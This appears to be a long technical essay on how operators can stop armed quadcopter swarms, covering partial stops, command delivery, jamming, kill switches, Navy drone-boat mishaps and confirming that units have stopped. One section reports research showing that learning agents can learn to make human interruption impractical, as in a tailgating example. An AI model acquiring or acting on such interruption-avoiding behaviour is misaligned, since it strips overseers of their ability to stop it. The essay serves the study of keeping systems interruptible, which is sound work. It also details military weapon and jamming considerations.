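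It also matters which function a robot has lost. In a worked example of 25 robots that collect and deliver items, *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) compares a swarm containing faulty robots with a smaller swarm from which those robots were removed before they could have any effect. By this measure, the swarm tolerated up to three robots that could not communicate with their neighbours and up to two that could not pick up items, but not even one that could not deliver. This is probably because a robot that cannot deliver still picks up items, which keeps them from robots that could deliver them. If its software kept bidding for targets, a quadcopter with a locked weapon could likewise keep them from quadcopters that could still attack.

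These findings apply best to a quadcopter ordered to hover with its radio on. Like a robot with dead motors, it stays in one place while its neighbours still count it as part of the group. If the swarm's rules keep each unit close to its neighbours, 20 hovering quadcopters could hold back many of the other 80. Blocked corridors matter less in the air because most units can fly over or around an obstacle, but they could matter in a narrow street.

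Deliberate stops are easier for a swarm to handle than faults in one way, because designers can program a healthy quadcopter to announce that it has stopped, while a broken one may be unable to report its fault. The stopped quadcopter's neighbours can then leave it out of the calculations that hold the formation together and still avoid hitting it. Deliberate stops are harder to handle in another way, because the 20 quadcopters around the coach would all stop at once and in the same place, while random faults usually leave gaps scattered through a swarm. A swarm that can lose 20 scattered units may still split in two when it loses 20 neighbouring ones.

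The experiments also measure how well the swarm completes its mission, which isn't what an operator wants to know after ordering a stop. The 20 quadcopters that keep their claim on the coach without attacking it prevent others from finishing the task. That would be a bad fault in the delivery example, but for the passengers it is the safest outcome short of a proper cancellation. Tuning a swarm to complete its mission despite such faults could therefore make it worse at respecting a partial stop.

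### How timing can make a stop go wrong

A swarm can perform better if its operator waits a while before giving another instruction, whereas a single robot usually performs worse the longer its operator leaves it alone. Walker and colleagues (2012) named this effect in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) attributes it to the time a swarm needs to stabilise after one instruction before it is ready for the next. A command that arrives before the swarm has settled can leave it in a worse state than the same command given later.

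For example, the operator might order the quadcopters to turn from north to east. If each one adjusts its heading to match its neighbours, the turn takes several seconds to spread through the formation. If the operator halts the ten units in the middle halfway through, they stop passing the turn on, so one group flies east while the other continues north. If the two groups start side by side, they separate at about 28 metres a second, and with a radio range of 500 metres they lose contact after roughly 18 seconds. If the operator had waited ten seconds longer to halt the same units, the turn would have been complete and all the moving units would have been on the same heading.

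A result from *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is consistent with this. In simulations of swarms that arrange themselves in a regular grid, robots that froze after a satisfactory grid had formed did not reduce its quality, because their neighbours already had the right spacing.

An operator should not wait for the swarm to settle before stopping an attack. A quadcopter diving at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in ten seconds, almost twice the 107 metres within which the operator can no longer prevent a hit. Locking a weapon does not depend on the shape of the formation, so an order to hold fire can take effect at any moment. Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay only orders about movement, such as returning or landing, and only for units that endanger no one by continuing to fly.

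The 2018 survey suggests judging how settled a swarm is by the time since the last instruction, how accurately the units follow the intended direction and how well they keep together. Control station software could use this estimate to delay a landing order for a few seconds while sending the hold-fire order at once. The operator should be able to override the delay, because the estimate may be least reliable when the swarm is behaving strangely.

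### What learning units learn from a stop

So far the reactions have come from rules that designers wrote, but units that learn can develop new ones. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. A stop usually reduces the reward, so the software may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

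El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what the others learn. An agent here is any program or machine that learns from its own actions. They illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for travelling fast and lose a little for driving too close together. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but is afraid to brake when the second car is right behind. The second car's software therefore learns to tailgate, even though nobody ever interrupted that car, and the front passenger can in practice no longer use the brake.

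During training, quadcopters could similarly learn to fly beneath one another if the trainer never orders a unit to land while another is directly underneath. They would learn this because it keeps their neighbours working and the group's reward high. The stop command would still work, but the trainer would rarely feel able to use it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions still let the agents explore all the situations they need to learn about, and that the probability of an interruption not affect how the agents update what they have learned. They prove that a learning method can meet both requirements under realistic conditions when each agent observes the actions of all the others. The same conditions are not enough when each agent takes account only of its own actions, because it then learns the effects of another agent's interruption as if they were part of the environment.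 If the agents can detect interruptions, however, they can discard the experience from those periods and learn as if no interruptions had occurred.

For a swarm, this means that software on the quadcopters still flying must register when others have received a stop command and exclude that period from learning. The result is mathematical and matters only while units are learning. A quadcopter whose software stays fixed during a mission cannot learn to evade stops in flight, though it may have learned to in training. Discarding the data may also leave the swarm poor at avoiding stopped units, so designers may have to add separate rules for avoiding them.

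### Stopped boats in two US Navy exercises

During a US naval test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly and became an obstacle to another. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the second boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report by David Jeans. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A person with direct knowledge attributed this collision, and an earlier accident in which a drone boat capsized its support boat, to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software.

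The collision shows what can happen when one unit stops and the others don't respond to a stationary neighbour, but it isn't evidence about stop commands, because nobody had ordered the first boat to stop. If a boat stops 200 metres ahead of another travelling at 15 metres a second, the second boat has about 13 seconds to turn or slow down. A stopped boat could send a warning, but boats from different manufacturers would need a common format for it. Ordering both boats to stop would probably have been safer than ordering only the one in front to stop.

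Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment on the accidents. Jeans also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the vessels. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but an executive said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the contract or the cause of the accidents, so the pause is not proof that L3Harris's software caused them.

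Two months before the collision, many boats stopped at once in another Navy exercise. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes an attempt to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and "automatically idled". The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

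The word "automatically" suggests that idling may have been a built-in response to instructions the boats could not accept. Anduril attributes the episode to a software fault, which could mean either that the idling was itself the fault or that the fault triggered a safeguard. If it was a safeguard, it kept the boats from acting on bad instructions but left them adrift in other vessels' way. Idle boats can't clear the area by themselves, so idling is safe only if someone has tow boats ready.

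The Navy said it handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military.

Anduril replied that the press had picked out a few setbacks from thousands of tests a year. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said engineers fixed the fault in the boats before testing resumed. The company also argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. That is a fair defence of finding the fault in an exercise, but it does not answer the sailors' complaint about what the company had told them.

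Sandboxx (2026) reports that the Navy later used BlackSea's model of drone boat, running Lattice, as a one-way attack craft against a decommissioned warship in the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. If an armed boat idles on its way to a target, the crew sent to tow it has to approach its explosives.

### Stopping one function in every unit

An operator can also stop one function in all 100 quadcopters without first diagnosing the fault. The order would lock every weapon and suspend the exchange of target data, but leave flight, collision avoidance and message relay running. No unit could then take over another's attack, and because the units keep moving together, none of them holds the others back or suddenly blocks their path. The operator can then look for the cause and release the units group by group, starting with those least likely to share the fault.

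This kind of order is a poor choice when the fault is in how the drones fly. A quadcopter heading for an airport is dangerous with or without a working weapon, and the operator has to land it or turn it back. The order doesn't suit loitering munitions either. A swarm defending a ship would again need an exception for incoming drones, which would require some of the diagnosis that the order was meant to avoid.

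A general hold also drains the batteries, and a five-minute investigation uses a sixth of a full charge. This gives the commander a reason to release the swarm before anyone has found the fault.

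## How does a stop command reach every unit?

A stop order works only on the units that receive it, whether it locks one weapon or lands all 100 quadcopters. The operator's transmitter can send the order directly, an access point can forward it, or the units can relay it to one another. All three routes lose some messages. A loss rate that is a minor problem when flying one drone is a serious one when 100 units have to receive the same command.

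### The chance that all 100 receive it

Suppose each quadcopter in a swarm of n receives a transmission with probability p, independently of the others. All n units then receive it with probability p^n. For 100 units with a 99% chance each, this is 0.99^100, or 37%. Nearly two stop commands in three would leave at least one missed unit, meaning one that keeps operating because it did not receive the command or did not carry it out. If each unit's chance is 99.9%, the command reaches the whole swarm 90% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each unit needs a 99.99% chance of receiving the command.

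The simplest remedy is to send the command again. If losses are also independent from one transmission to the next, a unit that receives each transmission with probability p misses all k of them with probability (1-p)^k. When p is 90%, one transmission reaches all 100 quadcopters about once in 38,000 attempts. Two transmissions reach them all 37% of the time, three 90% and four 99%. At one transmission every 150 milliseconds, the fourth leaves 0.45 seconds after the first, and a quadcopter flies 9 metres in that time.

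Repeating a stop command does not help when the cause of the lost messages persists and affects several units. Suppose five of the 100 quadcopters are behind a concrete building that completely blocks the signal, and the other 95 receive every message. A tester who counted messages would measure a 95% delivery rate, and the formula would then give a 99% chance that three transmissions reach the whole swarm, but even 300 transmissions would reach only 95 units.

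If each transmission independently has a 90% chance of reaching each of 100 units, and a stop command is sent ten times, the chance that any unit misses it is about one in 100 million. But a jammer can block the signal to all 100 units at once. If a jammer covers the whole area on 2% of missions, at least 2% of stop commands fail, and repeating them more times doesn't help until the jamming ends.

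Repeating a stop command therefore helps only if something has changed since the last transmission. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres a second crosses a radio shadow 60 metres wide in three seconds, so ten transmissions spread over five seconds may reach it when ten within one second would not. If the quadcopter is hovering in the shadow, the operator needs a transmitter or relay in another place. Getting past a jammer may require another frequency.

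### The Army's kill switch

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a direct broadcast system that the US Army Research Laboratory built for its swarm tests. The laboratory's safety procedure gave every drone its own observer and operator, which becomes impractical as the number of drones grows. With the kill switch, one person can disable any or all of the drones. A disabled drone crashes, which the designers preferred to having it fly away from the test range.

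Each drone carries a module with its own radio, battery and small computer. The module does not depend on the flight controller, the computer that keeps the aircraft stable, so it can act even if that computer has failed. When the module receives a kill command, it opens a relay (an electrically operated switch) and cuts power to the flight controller. The operator has a box with a numbered switch for each drone, a kill-all switch that overrides the others, and a revive-all switch that restores power. Reviving a drone in mid-air doesn't save it, because the flight controller restarts in a disarmed state.

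The station repeats a kill command about 6.7 times a second for as long as the operator leaves the switch on. The designers kept each command to one byte because the radio could hold only 20 messages in its usual 19-byte format, and if 21 arrived at once, it crashed and needed a restart. A single byte leaves no room for proof of who sent the command, which would matter if an enemy could transmit too.

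On the bench, the testers connected eight modules to indicator lights instead of drones. Every kill command took effect within a fraction of a second, even when they operated several switches together. They then took three modules to an open field, one of them attached to a drone standing on the ground 7 metres from the station with its rotors running. The drone's flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but the rotors turned for about 2.5 seconds more because the motor speed controllers had a separate power supply. Marshall and Everson consider this delay probably acceptable. If its rotors kept turning for that long, a quadcopter flying at 20 metres a second could travel 50 metres with nothing steering it.

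In a second field test, the testers drove one module away in the cab of a truck. The station received the module's heartbeat as far as the end of the field, 664 metres away, with several gaps of less than a few seconds. The gaps stopped after the testers adjusted the station's antenna, and the kill command still worked within a fraction of a second. The radio's specification gives a range of 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight, about 42 times the distance in the test. No drone flew in any of these tests. Marshall and Everson expect better reception in the air but acknowledge that nobody had verified this.

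The replies were less reliable than the commands. After switching off the power, each module sends a confirmation that turns on a light on the operator's box. When the testers killed all eight units at once, some lights came on late because the station's radio could not process all the replies in one cycle. It might pick up four of the eight, for example, apparently at random. The modules responded without noticeable delay.

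This difference would grow with the swarm. One kill-all byte can command 100 quadcopters as easily as eight, but 100 quadcopters send 100 replies. Suppose the station could pick up four random replies in each 150-millisecond cycle. After 15 cycles, or 2.25 seconds, about 54 of the 100 lights would still be off, and the last would come on after roughly 19 seconds. Marshall and Everson strongly recommend a different radio for more than eight drones. Even a prompt confirmation is not conclusive, because the module does not measure whether the power is actually off.

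By default, the module leaves the drone's power on. If the module's battery dies or its radio loses the link, the drone keeps flying, so a fault in the safety equipment cannot bring down a working drone. This is reasonable for protecting test drones, but it means the kill switch cannot stop a drone that is out of contact.

### Access points and their dead zones

An access point adds a link that every unit depends on. Suppose a swarm has 100 units, the operator's link to the access point works 99% of the time, and each unit's link to it works 99.9% of the time. A single command then reaches all 100 units 0.99 × 0.90 of the time, or a little under 90%. The operator's link fails 1% of the time, and then no unit receives the command. But the access point can be closer to the swarm than the operator is, and it can resend the command to any unit that has not acknowledged it.

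Two swarms built for OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, have used this arrangement. In one, CCAST, each vehicle has a modem that connects it to a mobile-phone base station (*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, 2023). Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues describe the other, Northrop Grumman's RISE, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

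The RISE team first used ordinary Wi-Fi. Before each exercise, they had to survey the site, choose where to put the access points, and supply each one with power and a network connection. The dense concrete buildings still left large dead zones where vehicles could not communicate. Taranta and colleagues add that CCAST's reliance on a base station raised the risk of collisions, because two neighbouring vehicles could exchange messages only if both were connected to the station.

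A dead zone blocks a stop command, as the shadow behind the building did in the earlier example. A vehicle misses every repeat of the command while it is inside the zone, so one that has stopped there stays out of reach.

### An overloaded mesh

The RISE team replaced Wi-Fi with a mesh of commercial radios, so that vehicles near a building could relay messages to those inside. In one exercise, a partner company's software automatically placed relay robots in a large building to keep the others connected.

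The first version of the mesh failed for a different reason. The team used their robot software's standard messaging system, which added a lot of traffic as the vehicles discovered one another. All the radios shared the same frequencies, so when many transmitted at once, their messages collided. The radios then resent the messages, causing more collisions. The network could not support more than a few tens of vehicles, and engineers from the messaging system's supplier could not make it work for hundreds.

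The team then wrote their own messaging system, which sends a message once to a whole group instead of sending a separate copy to each of 200 or more vehicles. Routine data goes out without guaranteed delivery, so a lost position report is not resent. Important messages carry sequence numbers, so a vehicle that receives number 14 after number 12 can detect that it missed number 13 and request that it be resent.

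This method suits a stop command well. If 97 of the 100 quadcopters receive it, the network carries three requests for a repeat instead of 97 acknowledgements. The sender also transmits its latest sequence number at intervals, so a unit can detect that it missed the command even if no new order follows. But a unit that receives nothing cannot tell that it missed the command.

In November 2021, one operator controlled 174 RISE vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The operator worked with a commander, a technician who monitored the vehicles and the network, a field officer, and eight or nine support staff. The exercise is good evidence that a mesh can carry orders to well over 100 vehicles, but weaker evidence that it can do so over long distances, because the town was only about 305 metres across.

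A network that can handle normal traffic may still be overloaded when the operator needs to stop the swarm. If 20 quadcopters drop out and the rest hold new auctions to reassign their tasks, the bids compete with the stop command for air time. Designers can reduce this risk by giving stop commands priority and making every unit briefly pause its other transmissions after receiving one.

### How fast relaying spreads a command

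Mathematicians have studied relaying under the name "rumour spreading". In the simplest version, every unit that has the message sends it to one other unit, chosen at random, in each round. *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* (2010) credits Frieze and Grimmett with showing in 1985 that the message reaches all n units in about log₂ n + ln n rounds. For 100 units, this is 6.6 + 4.6, or about 11 rounds.

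The two terms correspond to two phases. At first, almost every message reaches a unit that does not yet have the command, so the number of informed units doubles each round. Doubling from one to 100 takes log₂ 100 rounds. Later, most messages go to units that already have the command. When nearly all 100 units are transmitting, each remaining unit has about a 37% chance of not being picked in a given round. The number of uninformed units therefore shrinks to about 37% of its previous value each round, and this phase takes roughly ln 100 rounds. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, the command spreads in about 1.1 seconds, during which a quadcopter flies some 22 metres.

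Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, give the expected time for a message to reach every unit, to within a constant number of rounds, including for networks that lose messages. If each transmission succeeds with probability p, a network of n units needs about log₁₊ₚ n + (1/p) ln n rounds. For 100 units, that is about 12 rounds if 10% of messages are lost, one more than without losses, and about 21 if half are lost. A single broadcast with half of messages lost would miss about 50 of the 100 units. Repeated spreading can reach them all because each unit gets many chances to receive the message from different neighbours.

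Units can also ask each other for messages. In the push-pull protocol described by Doerr and Kostrygin, every unit contacts a random other unit in each round, and if either has the message, both have it afterwards. If half the contacts fail, their formula gives about 10 or 11 rounds to reach 100 units, half as many as with sending alone. To spread a stop command this way, each quadcopter would regularly ask a neighbour for the latest order, even when it has no reason to expect one.

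This method creates extra traffic. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) points out that units in the basic scheme do not know when to stop sending, and that the number of messages grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of units. In the example with 100 quadcopters, the first 11 rounds take about 430 transmissions, and the units would keep sending after that. Designers can set a limit on sending, but if it is too low, the last few units may never receive the command.

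These formulas assume that any unit can reach any other, which is not true of quadcopters with a radio range of 500 metres. In a tight group the network may be faster than the formulas predict, because one transmission reaches every neighbour in range. In a long chain it is less reliable. If a message needs ten hops and each succeeds 99% of the time, it reaches the far end about 90% of the time. Two separate chains with independent losses would raise this to about 99%.

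Extra chains of relays require more units. In simulations by Varadharajan and colleagues, 20 robots could maintain single links to four targets, while fourfold links to the same targets took 80. If most of the 100 quadcopters served as relays, few would be left for the task.

### Why a thinly spread swarm breaks into islands

Units cannot relay a stop command across a gap wider than their radio range. Whether a swarm has such gaps depends mainly on how many neighbours each unit has within radio range, on average.

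Mathematicians model a swarm's radio network by scattering n points at random and linking every pair closer than the radio range. *Mobile Geometric Graphs, and Detection and Communication Problems in Mobile Wireless Networks* (Sinclair and Stauffer, 2010) explains that such a network has two thresholds. On a flat surface, one large group contains a substantial share of the units if they average more than about 4.5 neighbours each, while below that the network consists only of small, separate groups. To connect every unit, the average has to exceed ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 units.

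The swarm needs an average number of neighbours well above the second threshold to be reliably in one piece. Kartun-Giles (2017), in *Connectivity and Centrality in Dense Random Geometric Graphs*, gives the probability that the network is in one piece as about e^(-e^(-c)), where c is the amount by which the average number of neighbours exceeds ln n. For 100 units, this probability is 37% at 4.6 neighbours, 90% at 6.9 and 99% at 9.2. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only as n grows without limit. They are also somewhat optimistic because units at the edge of the swarm have neighbours on only one side.

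This 37% chance arises for the same reason as the earlier one, where each unit had a 99% chance of receiving a broadcast. In both cases, one unit is left out on average, so the chance that no unit is left out is about 37%. Kartun-Giles explains that when a large, dense network is disconnected, it is usually because lone units have no other unit in range. A split into two large groups is very unlikely.

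With a radio range of 500 metres, each quadcopter covers a circle of 0.79 square kilometres. If the 100 quadcopters are scattered over a square 2 kilometres wide, they have about 20 neighbours each and almost certainly form one network. Over a square 5 kilometres wide, they have about three neighbours each, and the formula gives an average of four units with no neighbours and about a 1% chance that all the units are connected. A swarm that is easy to reach shortly after launch can therefore become hard to reach once it spreads out to search.

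The operator's direct broadcast can make up for some of this. To stop an island of ten units, the command needs to reach only one of them, which can pass it to the other nine. If each has an independent 90% chance of receiving the broadcast, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. Each of the four lone units has to receive the broadcast itself, so the chance that a single broadcast reaches all four is 66%.

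Designers can also arrange the swarm in a regular grid, although the quadcopters have to leave it to attack. In a grid of ten by ten quadcopters, 400 metres apart, every unit has a neighbour in range and the swarm spans a square 3.6 kilometres wide. If the same quadcopters were positioned randomly over that square, they would all be connected in a single network at most 79% of the time.

Buildings make islands more likely. Kartun-Giles finds that obstacles much smaller than the radio range have a negligible effect, while large ones isolate nearby units in proportion to the length of their edges. Units beside an obstacle also often connect the units on either side of it. A quadcopter at the corner of a large building may therefore be unusually important as a relay and unusually easy to cut off.

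Sinclair and Stauffer show that a message can reach every unit of a moving network even if the network is never all connected at once, because units carry the message with them and pass it on when they meet others. They prove that the time needed grows only slowly with the number of units. However, their proof requires the network to be above the first threshold, and the swarm spread over 5 kilometres is below it. For 100 units the two thresholds are nearly the same, so the proof adds little assurance for a swarm of this size.

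A quadcopter that lands as soon as it receives the stop command can no longer carry the command into range of units that missed it. This is another reason to lock the weapon first and land later.

Recent research treats broken networks as normal. *CC-OPI* (2026), which proposes a way for drones to divide tasks after a disaster, assumes that short-range links split the swarm into "disjoint information islands". Each drone works from its own information, which may be out of date, especially about distant drones. A stop command would face the same delay.

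Another approach is to move the drones until the network is reconnected. *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (2026) tested this on over 8,000 broken networks and reports that it restored connections while keeping the drones well spread out. This could help when a stop order can wait a few seconds. If two disconnected groups are 300 metres beyond radio range and a quadcopter from each flies towards the other at 20 metres a second, they need 7.5 seconds to regain contact, which is too long for a quadcopter that has begun its dive.

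### What changes under jamming

Closely spaced relays can carry a stop command into a jammed area where a direct broadcast fails. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the swarm uses, and whether a unit can receive a command depends partly on how strong the command is compared with the noise. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a quadcopter is 4 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the noise arrives 16 times stronger than the command. A neighbouring unit 250 metres away could relay the command at the same power, which would make it 16 times stronger than the noise when it reaches the quadcopter.

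The relay still has to receive the command first, and *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that a single disrupted link can cascade into a loss of communication across the whole network. Null-steering antennas reduce reception from a chosen direction, in this case the jammer's. If the operator's transmitter lies in the same direction, the antenna also suppresses the stop command, and the quadcopter needs a relay in a different direction.

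*Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) uses antennas that concentrate the signal in a chosen direction. Its software searches for the drone positions and antenna directions that give the swarm the most communication capacity despite interference. High capacity is useful for sharing video, but a stop command is tiny and must reach every drone. A formation with excellent overall capacity could still leave one drone without a link, so a designer concerned with stopping would improve the weakest link first.

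A March 2026 review, *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, recommends using special aircraft that fly high and stay up for a long time as relays. They have a line of sight over buildings and hills, which removes many radio shadows, but an enemy can also see them more easily. The review also cites a study in which drones trained under simulated jamming completed 40% more missions than drones with traditional protocols. That figure, too, measures mission success, not whether drones stop on command. The review also suggests coordination without radio, but this can let a jammed swarm carry on with its attack, as already described for robots with cameras.

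### A separate emergency channel

The RISE team kept a separate radio link for emergency commands only, instead of relying on the mesh. The operator could use this stop channel to order all aircraft to land and disarm immediately. It did not cover the ground vehicles, which made up 90 of the 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell.

If the mesh and the emergency channel each reach a given quadcopter 99% of the time and fail independently, the quadcopter misses both once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of reaching all 100 quadcopters then rises from 37% to 99%. Sending the command twice over one link gives the same gain, but a second channel can also work when the first has a lasting problem, such as an overload in the mesh.

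The RISE channel's independence from the mesh is doubtful. Both used the 2.4 GHz range, and some of the aircraft had mesh radios that worked only in that range, so a jammer covering it could have blocked both routes to those aircraft. The Army's kill switch used a band around 915 MHz. Using that band for an emergency channel alongside a 2.4 GHz mesh would force an enemy to jam two bands. The signal would also pass around some obstacles slightly better, because lower frequencies bend more. A quadcopter deep inside a concrete building could still miss the command on both channels.

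## How can an operator know that every unit has stopped?

Suppose the operator has ordered all 100 quadcopters to lock their weapons and land. To confirm that they have done so, the operator relies mainly on their replies, which can go missing just as orders can. If number 37 sends nothing, the operator can't tell from the screen whether it has landed with a dead radio, crashed, been shot down, or is still flying towards a target because it never received the order.

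If the order reaches each quadcopter 99% of the time and each reply gets back 99% of the time, all 100 replies arrive in only 13% of attempts. On average, two units are silent. About half of the silent units have stopped, because a reply is as likely to be lost as an order. If the losses are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of getting all 100 replies to 96%, but it doesn't help with a unit whose radio is dead. Slow replies, like the late confirmations in the Army's kill switch, make more units seem silent for a while.

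### The two generals problem

Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no number of confirmations can remove this kind of doubt on both sides. Jim Gray gave the problem its usual military form in 1978. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

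General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Once that arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement got through, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A does not know whether that message arrived. However many messages get through, the general who sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

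The proof works by counting delivered messages. If none arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. If k + 1 messages were enough, the sender of the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The generals must attack together or not at all, so the other general would also have to attack without receiving it. Then k messages would also be enough. Since zero messages are not enough, no number is. Halpern and Moses conclude that any procedure that reliably prevents a lone attack also prevents every attack, even when every messenger gets through.

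The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, anything that becomes common knowledge would have become so without any messages. Even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no procedure can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

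### What the proof leaves possible

The generals are stuck because attacking alone means defeat. A stop order avoids most of this difficulty because a quadcopter can usually lock its weapon safely whether or not the others do. Its software should therefore lock the weapon as soon as the order arrives. If every unit instead waited for proof that all the others would stop too, the swarm would be in the generals' position and no weapon would ever lock.

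The operator can also become certain about a particular unit. If unit 37 replies "weapon locked" and the report is true, the operator knows that the unit locked its weapon, even if the unit has no evidence that its reply arrived. No procedure can guarantee that a reply will arrive, so none can guarantee a report from every unit, though the operator may well get one from each when the radios work.

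The generals' problem applies in full when it is dangerous for one side to stop alone. Suppose two enemy commanders want to ground their swarms at noon, but each will do so only if certain that the other will. If the link between them can fail, no exchange of messages will get both swarms on the ground. Either one commander has to accept some risk, or they need a different way to check on each other.

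Units cannot coordinate an exactly simultaneous stop if nobody knows how long each message takes, even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two robots, R2 and D2, whose messages take either no time or a fixed short time, ε. R2 has to wait ε before it can be sure that D2 has the message. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε, and an exactly simultaneous stop would require infinitely many rounds.

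Real systems can achieve weaker kinds of coordination: acting together with high probability, within a short time window, or at a time stated in the message. If every message arrives within two seconds and no two clocks differ by more than a tenth of a second, an order sent at 14:00:00 can tell every quadcopter to halt at 14:00:02.1. They would then all halt within a tenth of a second of each other. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time.

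Having every unit wait until two seconds after the order was sent, and then halt together, could prevent a formation from splitting in the middle of a turn. It is a bad way to lock weapons, because a quadcopter that receives the order at once would stay armed for another two seconds while it flew 40 metres. Jamming also removes the guarantee that the order arrives within two seconds. A shared clock, however, provides some common knowledge without any messages, since at five o'clock everyone knows that it is five o'clock. Permissions that expire at a set time rely on this.

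### How long to wait for a reply

The control station's software needs a timeout, a set period of silence after which it reports a unit as missing, just as a quadcopter's software needs one to declare a lost link. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied networks in which every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. In such a network, no timeout can distinguish a dead unit from a slow one. Radio delays between quadcopters are not unlimited, but the designer faces the same choice as with a lost link: a short timeout causes more false alarms, and a long one delays the report of a missing unit.

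Suppose each of the 100 quadcopters sends one heartbeat a second, and one heartbeat in ten is lost at random. If the software reports a unit as missing after three missed heartbeats in a row, it will raise about 160 false alarms in a 30-minute flight with every unit working. If it waits for six, it will raise about one false alarm every six flights, but it will take six seconds to notice a real failure, during which a quadcopter flies 120 metres. In practice, lost heartbeats also tend to come in bunches. A quadcopter crossing a radio shadow 200 metres wide is silent for ten seconds, long enough to cause a false alarm even at the six-heartbeat setting.

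A timeout is only a signal to start looking for a unit. Until someone finds it, the other quadcopters may have to treat it as lost so that they can fill the gap it left, but an operator who has ordered a stop should treat it as armed and flying. If the control station removed "lost" units from its list, the screen could show 97 replies as a complete roll call.

A heartbeat alone is also poor evidence that a unit has stopped, because a quadcopter that missed the order sends heartbeats just as regularly as one that stopped. Each heartbeat should therefore include the unit's number, the last order it received and the state of its weapon. The weapon reading should come from a sensor on the lock, because the program that ordered the lock to close may report success even if the lock jammed.

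### Looking for silent units

Radar can help after an order to land. In the earlier example, a silent quadcopter had about a 50% chance of having missed the order. If a radar that detects a flying quadcopter nine times out of ten shows nothing, the chance that the silent unit is still in the air falls to about 9%. Further sweeps add little if the quadcopter is behind a hill. A small drone can also look like a bird on radar, and two that fly close together may appear as one. Radar is much less useful after an order to hold fire, because units that obey also stay in the air and radar cannot show whether a weapon is locked.

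A camera can show that a quadcopter is on the ground with its rotors still, and perhaps whether it landed or crashed, but not whether its software would accept an order to take off again. Someone also has to know where to point the camera. If a quadcopter stopped transmitting a minute ago while flying at 20 metres a second, it could be anywhere within 1.2 kilometres of its last reported position, an area of about 4.5 square kilometres.

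Neighbouring units may still receive a signal that is too weak to reach the operator. A quadcopter with a damaged antenna might be able to send its status to another 100 metres away, which could pass it on. The relayed report must include the time of the original signal, because a quadcopter last heard from 20 seconds ago may have flown 400 metres since. The control station also has to count units, not reports. If three neighbours report that number 37 has landed, poorly written software could record three landings and hide two missing units.

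Counting drones on the ground gives the firmest evidence, provided the searchers check serial numbers, since pieces of one wrecked quadcopter can land in two places and be counted twice. It is also the slowest method. If searchers have found 97 of 100 drones, they still have to find the other three or show that nothing is left of them. A commander can't easily use a ground search to check whether an area is safe for medics, because any drone still active could attack the searchers.

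### When every unit reports that it is idle

Even a complete set of true reports can mislead the operator, because the units send them at different moments. Suppose the operator's software asks each of 100 quadcopters in turn whether it is still working on an attack. Number 5 replies that it is idle. Number 80, which is still handing out targets, then sends a target to number 5, finishes its work and replies that it is idle too. The operator now has 100 reports of idle units, each true when sent, but the message from number 80 will restart number 5 when it arrives.

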